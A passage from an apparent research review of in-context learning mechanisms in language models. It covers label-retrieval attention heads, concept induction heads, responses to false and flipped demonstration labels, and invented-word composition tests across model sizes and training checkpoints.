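On the associative-lookup view, the model first infers what kind of thing each input is, then retrieves the label that the prompt attached to that kind. Unlike ordinary induction heads, which match tokens, the heads that do this match kinds of input. Inference and lookup are therefore two steps of one process on this view, whereas the copying and contextual-inference views treat them as rival explanations.

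*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) proposed that attention heads compare the meaning of the query with that of the demonstration before each label, and copy more from the labels whose demonstrations match best. Gao and Gao later traced such a process from the demonstrations to the answer, mainly in the base model Qwen3-4B.

### From the demonstrations to the answer

Here is a short prompt of the kind they used, with sentences made up for illustration:

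```
A fox ran across the frozen field → foo
The bread came out of the oven → bar
Two owls nested in the barn → foo
She salted the soup and stirred it → bar
The horse drank from the stream →
```

Here "foo" marks animals and "bar" marks food, so the answer is "foo". Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, and according to Gao and Gao it would process this prompt roughly as follows:

1. In the early layers, some heads detect that a label has occurred before. This signal travels to the final arrow, where it switches on the retrieval in step 4.
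2. In the middle layers, about twenty heads carry the class of each sentence to the label after it. The hidden state at the first "foo" now contains both the label's identity and the class "animal".
3. At the final arrow, the model computes the class of the horse sentence. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 do much of this work.
4. In the upper layers, about ninety heads compare this class with the classes at the four labels. They attend more to the two labels marked "animal" and copy "foo" to the arrow.
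5. The last layers turn the copied information into a prediction. About two dozen other heads push against "bar", because it is the latest label.

The hidden state at each label therefore works like an entry in a lookup table. The model finds the entry by its class and retrieves the label.

### Changing a label or a sentence

To test these steps, Gao and Gao measured how strongly the model preferred the right label. They divided the right label's probability by the other label's and took the natural logarithm, which gives a margin in nats. If the right label, "foo", has a probability of 60% and "bar" has 20%, the ratio is 3 and the margin is about 1.1 nats. Each additional nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

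They then changed the prompts and measured how far the margin for the original answer moved in Qwen3-4B:

| Change to the prompt | Average change in margin | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two labels throughout | −7.18 nats | about 1,300 times smaller |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 nats | about 18 times smaller |
| Replace one sentence with another of the same class | +0.08 nats | about 8% larger |

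The sizes of the first two results can't be compared, because one experiment changed every label and the other changed one sentence out of six. The results are also unsurprising by themselves, since any model that follows the demonstrations should react to both changes. The mechanism by which each change affected the answer matters more.

For each token, an attention head uses one set of numbers, the key, to determine how much to attend to the token, and another, the value, as the information to copy. Gao and Gao patched the keys and values separately at the labels. In layers 21 to 29, the values accounted for 86% of the effect of swapping the labels. When they changed a sentence instead, the keys in those layers accounted for 2.35 nats of the 2.87-nat effect. So the class of a sentence mostly affects how much the heads attend to its label, and the label's identity affects what they copy.

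The same-class replacement tests whether the heads match wording. Suppose we replace the owl sentence with one about a goat. The words change, but the sentence is still about an animal and still has the label "foo". If the answer depended on finding the original words, this change should weaken it. On average the margin hardly moved, and the 95% interval for the change, from −0.07 to +0.23, includes zero. Replacements that also changed the class, such as a sentence about cheese, had a large effect, so the systematic effect comes from class.

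Wording may still matter in individual prompts. An interval that wide across 168 prompts suggests that single margins typically moved by about a nat, some up and some down, which the average doesn't show. The experiment also doesn't show whether a horse counts as a better match for a donkey than for a wasp.

Some classes in these experiments were defined by spelling rather than meaning. In some prompts, made-up words ending in "-om" had one label and those ending in "-ak" had the other. Gao and Gao later tested more natural distinctions, including animals against food and English against Spanish, and found that labeling these also depended heavily on the same heads.

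Retrieval also failed when the model did not represent the class. Qwen3-4B did not learn to sort words by their third letter, no matter how many demonstrations it saw. In another such task, Gao and Gao added the missing class information directly to the hidden states at the matching labels and the query, and accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The later steps could evidently use the class once it was there, which is good evidence that the lookup depends on a separate step that infers the class.

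### Switching retrieval on and correcting for order

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would often be wrong. In Qwen3-4B, repeated labels help trigger retrieval. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

More demonstrations could help for other reasons, so Gao and Gao also compared two versions of a prompt with the same sentences and the same number of tokens. One version used two labels twice each, and the other used four different labels. Without a repeat, the retrieving heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. A head's attention always adds up to 100%, so when a head has nothing to retrieve, its attention still has to go somewhere, and it goes to the first token by default. One head gave that token 91% of its attention, which fell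 to 37% when Gao and Gao added the repeat signal artificially.

The signal's effect on the answer was less consistent. Adding it at its natural strength clearly helped Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but in the main test across sizes, the gain in the 4-billion-parameter model was only 0.25 nats, with an interval that included zero. Llama-3.2-3B depended much less on repetition, producing a label for 67% of prompts without a repeat, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. How much the signal matters for a proxy label that occurs only once may therefore depend on the model.

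Gao and Gao also trained very small models from scratch to see when such a signal would develop. It did not develop when retrieval always gave the right answer, but it did when they made the answer unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, so that a repeated label was the only sign that retrieval would work. This suggests why a model trained on ordinary text might develop one.

The heads that suppress the latest label correct a different problem, which is that the retrieving heads favour labels near the end of the prompt. In the example, this would pull the answer towards "bar". Switching off 24 of the suppressing heads raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads, but the model was then biased towards whichever label came last. The suppressing heads make the model less confident on average and also less sensitive to the order of the examples.

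### When the labels are real words

The labels "animal" and "food" help the model in a way that "foo" and "bar" do not. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B the same sentences with "animal" and "food" as labels, first used correctly and then swapped, so that "food" marked animals. The model preferred the label consistent with the demonstrations by 5.40 nats with the ordinary labels and by 0.35 nats with the swapped ones.

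With ordinary labels, the demonstrations and the meanings of the words favour the same answer. With exchanged labels, they favour opposite answers. If the two influences simply add up and are equally strong in both prompts, we can separate them:

```
following the demonstrations: (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.87 nats
following word meaning:       (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.52 nats
```

(The first figure matches the result for replacing a sentence only by coincidence.) A 4-billion-parameter model shown exchanged labels follows the demonstrations by only a narrow margin.

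The part that follows the demonstrations used the same kinds of heads as before, but many more of them when the words were real. The part that follows word meaning came mostly from elsewhere in the model. So retrieval from the prompt and stored knowledge can both contribute to one answer.

The balance shifts toward the demonstrations as model size increases. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the two parts were about equal, at 1.07 nats for the demonstrations and 1.10 for word meaning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they were 3.90 for the demonstrations and 2.85 for word meaning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction training made both parts about 2.5 times larger but hardly changed their ratio.

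### Copying a word or copying its meaning

The retrieving heads in this account search by class but copy a particular label. Feucht and colleagues found heads that instead copy a meaning, which the model can express in another word. They call these concept induction heads, to distinguish them from token induction heads, which copy text exactly.

Feucht and colleagues searched for these heads using words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head helps the model write the next token. They looked for heads whose output just before the word made its second token more likely, which suggests that these heads carry more than the next token. The heads they found tended to attend to the end of a word, where earlier research had found that models gather its meaning.

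Switching off the concept heads in Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect how well it copied random tokens. The model needed its token heads to copy random tokens, but not for the other tasks. It could copy ordinary English words with either set of heads switched off, which suggests that it has two ways to copy them. The separation between the two sets was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

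In a patching experiment, Feucht and colleagues showed that the concept heads carry a word's meaning. They took the heads' outputs from a prompt that translated the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching the function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but kept the original meaning.

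In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of the concept heads to identify the part of a hidden state that these heads normally copy. They then tested whether arithmetic could solve analogies, for example whether Athens minus Greece plus China comes closest to Beijing. This worked 80% of the time with the selected part and 47% with the whole hidden state. The concept heads therefore seem to pass on relations between meanings while leaving out much of the information about spelling.

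These results extend the idea of lookup, because a model that copies a meaning can write a word that appears nowhere in its prompt. But in the translation task, the prompt already contains a word with that meaning, whereas in the reverse dictionary task the model first has to work out the meaning from a description.

### How far the account reaches

Gao and Gao tested three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on short sentences, mostly with two classes and up to 12 demonstrations. They also found the main parts in other sizes of Qwen3, up to 8 billion, and in one instruction-trained model. The effects varied in strength. Replacing a sentence with one of the other class moved Llama-3.2-3B's answer by only 0.23 nats on one set of prompts, but by 0.86 to 1.92 nats on another, depending on the labels.

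There is evidence that larger models use a similar process, and there are signs that they also use others. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same steps in models with up to 70 billion parameters on real classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. With four demonstrations, Llama 3 8B was 68.6% accurate. Blocking attention from the final arrow to the labels reduced accuracy by 10 points, while removing the demonstrations reduced it by 18 points. The demonstrations must therefore have helped in some way that did not require the final arrow to read the labels directly.

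The models' answers also look partly like the result of lookup. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three chat models with two simple classifiers that received the same examples. One classifier gave the most common label among the examples closest in meaning to the query, and the other, logistic regression, fitted a rule to the examples. The chat models agreed slightly more with the nearest-example classifier, especially when the examples were relevant. But accurate classifiers will often agree even if they work differently. On film reviews with ten examples, the nearest-example classifier was right 72% of the time and the chat models 90% to 93%, so the models must have used knowledge that the labels did not supply.

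Some tasks require the model to retrieve something other than a label. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that turn tokens into abstract variables, heads that predict the next variable, and heads that retrieve the token that variable stands for. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traces this process in three model families and finds that individual heads contribute up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one.

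In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which used the wrong operation. When the misleading example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the wrong operation 81% of the time. The model had to apply that operation to new numbers, so it had taken a rule from the misleading example instead of repeating its result.

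### What the other views would accept and dispute

The model does copy its answer from the prompt, so a defender of the copying view could accept nearly all of the foo-and-bar account. They might say that sorting sentences into two classes is only a more flexible kind of matching. But the heads spread their attention over the labels of the matching class instead of picking the single closest line and repeating its label. Each head's total attention to those labels stays roughly constant as their number grows. One head in Qwen3-4B put 18% of its attention on them when there were six and 19% when there were nine.

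On the task-recognition view, the model learned in training to tell animals from food, and the influence of real label words also comes from stored knowledge. Yang and colleagues also support this view with their finding that ordinary induction heads mainly help a model recognise the possible labels. But the heads that Gao and Gao describe match on class, so they also help the model choose between those labels. Recognising that the task is to sort sentences by topic is not enough for a model to determine whether "foo" means animals or food, so it has to get that from the pairs in the prompt.

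In the contextual-inference view, too, a model has to interpret an input before it can answer, and there is evidence that demonstrations improve this interpretation. Cho and colleagues compared the models' hidden states with sentence representations from a separate model designed to produce them. The match improved as they added demonstrations. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that Gemma-2 2B first interprets examples in context and then combines them, although the first step matters more for some tasks than others.

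Defenders of the view that models infer concepts would dispute that retrieval from the prompt explains the reverse dictionary results. In the foo-and-bar task, the right answer is always one of the labels in the prompt. In the proxy-label test, the line closest in meaning to the query is the one labelled K. Lookup by meaning can explain why a model might answer "K", even if we reworded the description, but it can't explain how a model answers "dog" when that word isn't in the prompt.

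## What makes a model stop repeating the false label

As correct examples accumulated, LLaMA3-70B stopped writing "K" and started writing "dog". These two changes may have different causes. A model could stop writing "K" without starting to write "dog", for example by writing "crepe", "animal" or another letter, so an explanation has to cover both.

Xu and colleagues credit the relations between the query concept and the other concepts in the prompt. But the other lines may simply show the model that the task is to name the thing described. They may also make K look out of place among ordinary words. Or the model may avoid any label that has already appeared. These explanations make different predictions:

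| Explanation | False labels | LLaMA3-8B | Repeated label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations among concepts | "Accordion" is easier to resist than a letter or string, because its meaning clashes with the description | Partial recovery, if smaller models represent relations less well | No decline, unless other concepts interfere |
| Recognition of the naming task | "Accordion" is easier to resist, because letters and strings suggest a code | Slower but full recovery | Decline to the standard level, but not below it |
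| Rejection of odd-looking labels | Letters and strings are easiest to resist | Letters and strings are easiest to resist | No decline |
| Avoidance of labels that have appeared | No difference between kinds | No difference between kinds | Decline, possibly below the standard level |
| **What happened** | LLaMA3-70B gave up all three kinds | Partial recovery, worst with letters and strings | Slight decline, eventually below the standard level |

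All four explanations concern the effect of the additional lines. There are no additional lines at N=1, so the model's repetition of the false label there needs a separate explanation. For example, attention heads may match the repeated description and copy what followed it.

### Relations between concepts or recognition of the task

The relations explanation fits the difference between labels in LLaMA3-8B fairly well, since "accordion" clashes in meaning with the wolf description and K does not. But the clash is already present at N=1, where the model still copies the label. Lines about pancakes and moons add no information about wolves or accordions, so they must somehow make the clash matter. They would do that if they helped the model recognize the task as naming, because the meaning of "accordion" matters only if the labels are names rather than codes.

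Task recognition explains the partial recovery less well. LLaMA3-8B can do the standard task when its prompt contains only correct lines, so it can evidently tell from them that it should name things. One false line among two dozen should not prevent this, yet the model never regained its normal accuracy. The matching line may still influence a smaller model after it has recognised the task, or the model may treat the wolf description as an exception whose label is K.

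Both explanations have trouble accounting for the results in the condition with the correct label. Xu and colleagues suggest that the other concepts can outweigh the matching line. But standard prompts contain the same kind of other lines and no matching line, so even if the other concepts completely cancelled the matching line's influence, accuracy should fall only to the standard level. Accuracy fell below that level, so if the two conditions tested comparable concepts, the matching line seems to have made the model less likely to write the correct word that followed it.

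### Do models reject odd-looking labels?

LLaMA3-8B resisted "accordion" more easily than K or "qzvtrbk", the opposite of what we would expect if models rejected labels because they looked wrong. The smaller model is unlikely to have failed to detect the odd labels, because a letter differs from a word far more obviously than an accordion differs from a dog.

A better defence concerns LLaMA3-8B's wrong answers. Xu and colleagues describe its performance with meaningless labels as particularly poor, but it may not always have answered "K". A model that avoided K but still treated the labels as codes might output another letter, which would count as neither a copy nor a right answer. The share of such answers is 100% minus the sum of the two plotted rates. If it is large for letters and strings, the smaller model may have avoided the particular label without identifying the task.

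But a tendency to reject odd labels does not explain the results with the correct word. "Dog" looks like every other label in the list, so nothing about its form should lead a model to drop it.

Some evidence also suggests that models adopt a meaningless label more readily than a meaningful one that is wrong. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) gave models sentiment examples with arbitrary labels, such as A for every negative review and B for every positive one. The models learned these labels more slowly than the ordinary ones, but faster than "positive" and "negative" with their meanings swapped. A letter has no prior meaning for the model to override, which may be why LLaMA3-8B stopped repeating "accordion" more readily than K.

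### Do models avoid labels that have already appeared?

A tendency to avoid repeating labels would help the model when the repeated label is false and hurt it when the label is correct. This is an inference from the published results, which do not test it.

The two effects should differ greatly in size. Suppose that the habit makes any label that has appeared ten times less likely relative to all other answers. With invented starting probabilities, three prompts might turn out like this:

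| Matching line ends in | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K 60, dog 30 | K 6, dog 30 | Changes from "K" to "dog" |
| dog | dog 90, hound 5 | dog 9, hound 5 | Stays "dog" |
| crepe | crepe 70, blini 20 | crepe 7, blini 20 | Changes from "crepe" to "blini" |

(The figures after the change no longer add up to 100, but only their order affects which answer the model writes.) "K" drops out of first place because another answer was close behind it, and a correct word drops only when its lead was also narrow. We would therefore expect copied false labels to fall sharply and accuracy with correct labels to fall slightly, which is what Xu and colleagues found. If this explanation is right, the additional errors with correct labels should mostly be words for similar things, such as "blini" for "crepe".

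The prompt itself gives the model little reason to infer a rule against repeats. If we drew 24 names at random from the 1,854 concepts in THINGS, allowing repeats, all 24 would differ about 86% of the time, so we should expect a list without repeats whether or not a rule forbids them. Any habit of avoiding repeats would have to come mostly from training, since glossaries and vocabulary lists rarely give the same entry twice. But they also rarely give the same description twice, and the query repeats an earlier description.

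The repeated-label signal that Gao and Gao found suggests how a lack of repeats could reduce copying. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that retrieve labels work well only when some label occurs at least twice in the prompt. The model can then also retrieve a label that occurs once, as long as the others repeat. No label repeats in a proxy-label prompt, so this kind of retrieval would be mostly off.

However, the signal is missing both at N=1, where LLaMA3-70B copied K, and at N=24, so its absence cannot by itself explain why the model's behavior changed. It could explain the change only if the pressure against retrieval grew as the list of different labels got longer. Gao and Gao measured the signal in prompts with four demonstrations, so their results leave this open. When they switched off sixteen heads that detect repeats, the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeated labels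 fell by only about half, and they do not know where the other half comes from. The signal also mattered less in Llama-3.2-3B, the model in their study most closely related to the ones that Xu and colleagues tested.

Avoidance cannot explain replication at N=1 or the switch to "dog", which also requires the model to recognise that the task is naming. Together, recognition and avoidance could explain most of the results. Recognition would account for the right word and the differences between labels, and avoidance for the fall below standard accuracy. Neither requires the model to relate dogs to pancakes. They would not explain LLaMA3-8B's partial recovery, unless copying from a matching line is more persistent in smaller models.

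### False labels that belong to the task

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-J usually repeated the wrong label of a matching review, even though the prompts normally contained 16 demonstrations. GPT-J is much smaller than LLaMA3-70B and was scored differently, but we might expect the two tasks to give different results even in the same model.

In the review task, the wrong label for one review is the right label for many others, so every correct line that ends in "terrible" shows that "terrible" is a possible answer. Correct lines about other objects don't make K more plausible. A wrongly labelled review can also fit the task, because reviews can be mixed or sarcastic and people disagree about them, but no reading of the wolf description makes K the name of the animal.

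Repetition also works differently when sixteen reviews share two labels. At least one label must repeat, so avoiding labels that have already appeared would not help the model, and a signal like the one in Qwen3-4B would switch retrieval on. "Accordion" is an intermediate case because it belongs to the broad class of object names but appears only once in its prompt.

Lyu and colleagues tested labels from outside the task. They paired reviews with labels at random, using either the original labels, synonyms such as "good" and "bad" for "great" and "terrible", or unrelated English words. GPT-J classified the queries better with unrelated words than with the original labels, and better still with synonyms. The result shows that wrong labels from outside the task reduce accuracy less under this kind of scoring. It cannot show whether GPT-J copies those labels less, because the test allowed only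 the original labels as answers. A fair comparison would attach either "terrible" or K to the same matching review and let the model generate any answer.

### Flipped labels and model size

The proxy-label test contains one false line among correct ones. In flipped-label experiments, every demonstration is false in the same way. For example, all positive reviews are labelled "negative" and all negative ones "positive". The query is a new review, so it matches none of the demonstrations. A model that relies on the meanings of the labels will give the true label, while one that follows the demonstrations will give the opposite label.

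*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, PaLM and other models of the time on prompts with 16 examples per class, flipping more and more of the labels. The accuracy of small models barely changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing all its answers would have given about 10%. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. Instruction training made PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. The base models fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-trained versions never fell below guessing.

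In both this experiment and the proxy-label test by Xu and colleagues, the larger models did what most of the prompt supported. The results seem to conflict because the larger model in the proxy-label test was better at giving up a false label, while the larger models here were more likely to follow false labels. The shared pattern fits explanations in which a model weighs all the lines, such as task recognition, better than the idea that larger models simply rely more on stored knowledge.

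Kossen and colleagues disputed the claim that small models do not respond to flipped labels. They tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, adding examples until the prompt was full, and found that the models predicted the flipped labels more accurately than chance. But the predictions stayed less certain than with ordinary labels and stopped improving after a point. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once the prompt contained enough examples.

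*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) concludes that prompts with a few examples cannot override the meanings of labels in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Averaged over eight tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 69.5% without demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. The paper's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero in every test. But this rate counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which are always different, so it would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

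The accuracy figures are more useful. These are the percentages of film reviews for which five of the eight models gave the true label:

| Model | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 86.6% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-trained | 93.1% | 90.1% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
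| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-trained | 90.7% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

The figures leave out unrecognisable answers and there were only two labels, so every counted answer that was not the true label was the flipped one. The base LLaMA model therefore followed the flipped labels in 62.6% of counted answers after eight examples. Its accuracy was still falling steeply, and Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples for two-class tasks. The prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which favoured the true label. So at least one small model could mostly follow flipped labels, though Gemma-3-4B largely resisted them.

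The base LLaMA model scored 78.5% after seeing one wrong label on a review other than the query, only slightly below the 82.7% it scored after one correct example. In the proxy-label test, the LLaMA3 models copied a single false label when it was attached to the query's own description. The tasks and prompts differ, but the contrast suggests that copying at N=1 depends on the description being repeated, not just on the label being false.

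Even smaller models respond to consistent flips. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) tested seven models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including two that use no attention. All of them scored higher on flipped labels with demonstrations than without, and those built mainly on attention gained most from further examples. This comparison somewhat overstates what the models learned from the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, a model tends to give the true label, which counts as wrong here, so it can improve just by giving that label less often. Still, the results make it less likely that LLaMA3-8B's recovery was partial because models of its size cannot use the evidence in a whole prompt.

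### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Xu and colleagues varied the kind of false label and the number of correct lines. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary other features of the prompt. They should record both how often the model writes the false label and how often it writes the right word.

One option is to take the other lines from a different task:

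```
France ⇒ Paris
Japan ⇒ Tokyo
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒ K
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒
```

The lines about capitals show that labels are words and that they do not repeat, but not that each label names the thing on the left. If the model stops repeating K as readily as before, the cause is probably K's odd appearance or a habit of avoiding repeats. If it keeps repeating K, that favours task recognition or relations among concepts. Some evidence suggests that additional text alone does not weaken copying. In the invented-word test by Yang and colleagues, deleting unrelated lines had little effect, while removing the closest example made the copied answer less likely.

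Comparing related concepts with unrelated ones would test the relations explanation, the only one that clearly predicts that lines about other animals will help more. The experimenter would have to choose objects that the model can name equally well, since an object it cannot name is poor evidence that the task is naming. The model might also infer from an all-animal list that the task is only to name animals, which would rule out "accordion" for a different reason. A false label that is also an animal, such as "hamster", would avoid this problem. If Xu and colleagues are right about conflicts among demonstrations, related concepts should cause a larger decline than unrelated ones when the label is correct.

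If the avoidance explanation is right, the model should answer "K" again when other labels repeat. One way to test this is to give "crepe" twice with two different descriptions. Repeating a whole line would be a worse test, because it would also show the model that a repeated description keeps its label, which is another reason to answer "K". Xu and colleagues already have suitable descriptions, because GPT-3.5 wrote three new definitions of every object for their test of rewording. If repeating other labels made the model copy K more often, and also make fewer mistakes when the repeated label was correct, avoidance would be the likely cause.

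Adding copies of the false line would show whether its share of the prompt matters or only the number of correct lines. For example, the share is the same with two false lines and six correct ones as with six false and eighteen correct. In other experiments, Wang and colleagues held the share of correct labels fixed while increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 32. More demonstrations reduced accuracy when a quarter or fewer of the labels were correct, but improved it for most models when three-quarters were correct. The share evidently mattered, although their queries did not repeat any demonstrations. A second copy of the false line would also make K a repeated label. If the model uses a signal like the one in Qwen3-4B, copying should increase sharply from one copy to two and much less from two to three.

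Experiments need to control for position separately, because a false line may lose influence simply by being further from the query. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of correct and flipped examples in different orders, and the models favoured whichever kind came last. Gao and Gao found a similar bias in the heads that retrieve labels, and other heads that counteract it. In Qwen3-4B, reordering the demonstrations left the average preference for the right label unchanged, but on half of the prompts it changed the preference by more than a nat, a factor of at least 2.7 in the ratio of probabilities. An average over many prompts could therefore hide large effects of position. Testing the false line in first, middle and last position at every N would reveal them.

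The remaining control is to describe something that has no name, such as an invented animal that eats copper and sleeps in chimneys, so that the model has no stored word that could compete with K. If the model still stops answering K as correct lines about real objects accumulate, then something in those lines makes K less likely directly. If it continues to answer K, then it probably stops doing so in the ordinary test because recognizing the task makes a stored word such as "dog" more likely.

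## Tests in which the model cannot already know the answer

In the proxy-label test, LLaMA3-70B can write "dog" despite the K because it learned the word in training, so it is hard to tell how much of the answer came from the prompt. Gao and Gao's foo-and-bar prompts avoid this problem, since nothing in training links "foo" to animals. But the right answer is always one of the labels in the prompt, so a model can retrieve it by matching classes. A stricter test needs an answer that the model has neither memorised nor seen in the prompt, so that it has to work the answer out from the demonstrations.

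### Building a word from its parts

The invented-word prompts in *From Copying to Composition* meet both conditions. Here is a shortened one:

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

The first four lines define an ending for each of four words. The next three combine endings, with size first and number second, but no line pairs "big" with "many". Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while reusing the endings of the closest example, the big zud, gives *wug-or-um*. The real prompts contain two lines of each kind in random order.

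Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities of these two answers:

```
P(copy) = p(wug-or-um) / (p(wug-or-um) + p(wug-or-nak))
```

A value of 1 means that the model gives all the probability shared by the two answers to the copied one, and 0.5 means that it finds them equally likely. They tested 17 models on 320 prompts each. Six models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three fell between. The table shows seven of the 17. Its third column gives the share of prompts on which the correct form was the most probable of the four possible combinations, where guessing would give 25%. The last three columns show what the models wrote when they had no options to choose from:

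| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Wrote correct form | Wrote copied form | Wrote another combination from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% | 16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.75 | 5% | 1% | 19% | 42% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% | 3% |
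| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Within most model families, larger models copied less. P(copy) fell from 0.86 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.02 in the largest, and it also fell with size in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. Only the Pythia models copied heavily at every size. Size alone does not explain the differences between families, because Pythia-12B mostly favoured the copied answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh of its size, favoured the correct one.

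P(copy) covers only the two forms, so a model with a high P(copy) may still write something else. Pythia-1.4B wrote the copied form on 19% of prompts. More often it wrote another combination from the prompt, such as *wug-il-nak*, or stopped after one ending. Reusing one of these other combinations is also a kind of copying, so P(copy) misses some of the copying it is meant to detect.

Both endings of *wug-or-nak* are in the prompt, so a model could still produce it by copying, if it looked up the two endings separately. But it has to choose each ending by what the query asks for. Finding the line most similar to the query and repeating its endings always gives the wrong answer here.

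### Hiding parts of the prompt

To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, Yang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to selected tokens at the point where it had to answer. The tokens stayed in the prompt, and the rest of the model could still use them. They hid the ending -um in the closest example in one version and the word "many" in the query in another.

They then measured the margin, in nats, by which the model preferred the correct form to the copied one:

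| Model | Full prompt | After hiding | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | −2.1 nats | -um in the closest example | +2.6 nats |
| Qwen3-8B | +8.9 nats | "many" in the query | −1.5 nats |

With the full prompt, Pythia-2.8B gave the copied answer about eight times the probability of the correct one. When the "-um" in the closest example was hidden, it gave the correct answer about 13 times the probability of the copied one. Hiding "many" in the query shifted Qwen3-8B the other way, toward the copied answer. Hiding unrelated lines made almost no difference to either model. Pythia's choice therefore depended more on the closest example, while Qwen's depended more on the query.

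Pythia models can use the query to choose among forms they have seen in the prompt, but they can rarely build a new one. In an activation-patching experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the requested word with one from a prompt that asked for the opposite, for example "one" instead of "many". When the prompt already showed the newly requested combination, the Pythia models wrote the matching form 59% to 69% of the time. When the combination was missing, they wrote the matching form at most 8% of the time, while Qwen3-8B did so 91% of the time.

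### How the answer changes during training

The developers of OLMo-2-7B released copies of the model saved at many points in its training, so Yang and colleagues could follow how its answers developed:

| Training tokens | What the model had begun to do |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Start its answer with the requested word, such as "wug" |
| 76 billion | Give the right ending for the first feature, such as size |
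| 224 billion | Write combinations that the prompt shows |
| 338 billion | Give the right ending for the second feature, such as number |
| 336 to 630 billion | Depend more on the query than on the closest example |
| about 1.5 trillion | Rank the missing combination first more often than chance |
| about 3.6 trillion | Write the missing combination without being given options |

By about 340 billion training tokens, the model could do each part of the task separately. Soon afterwards, hiding "many" began to affect its answer more than hiding the -um did. Yet it still scored below 25% on the missing combination for most of the next trillion tokens. A model that copies scores worse than one that guesses, because it consistently favours a wrong answer. Accuracy alone would not have shown the change in what the model was relying on.

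The later dates are approximate. They come from curves fitted to the results, and a second set of prompts gave a date of 1.8 trillion tokens for above-chance accuracy. The last milestone is also a low threshold, requiring the right form on only 15% of prompts. Even the released model, which had some further training, produced the right form on only 30%.

The same order appeared in some other models, including OLMo-3-7B and Comma-v0.1-1T, but in an older OLMo model, accuracy rose before the query had permanently become the stronger influence. When Yang and colleagues replaced the word endings with arbitrary codes, the two changes happened at about the same time even in OLMo-2-7B.

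The Pythia models might copy because their training was short. It ended at about 300 billion tokens, before OLMo-2-7B had shifted away from copying in its own training. But more training is not always enough, because OLMoE-1B-7B still favoured the copied answer after 5 trillion tokens.

### Suppressing copying and practising the task

Removing copying neurons helped some of the models that Ali and colleagues tested, but those models already had another way to find the answers. Yang and colleagues tested whether suppressing copying would also help a model that could not yet build the missing form. They trained SmolLM2-360M on about a billion more tokens while penalising ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer. The share of attention these heads gave to the closest ending fell from about a third to less than 1%. The model still slightly favoured the copied answer, with a P(copy)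 of about 0.56, and never wrote the correct one.

The penalty covered only ten heads, so other heads may have kept copying. But less copying can help only if the model has a better answer available, and this model apparently did not.

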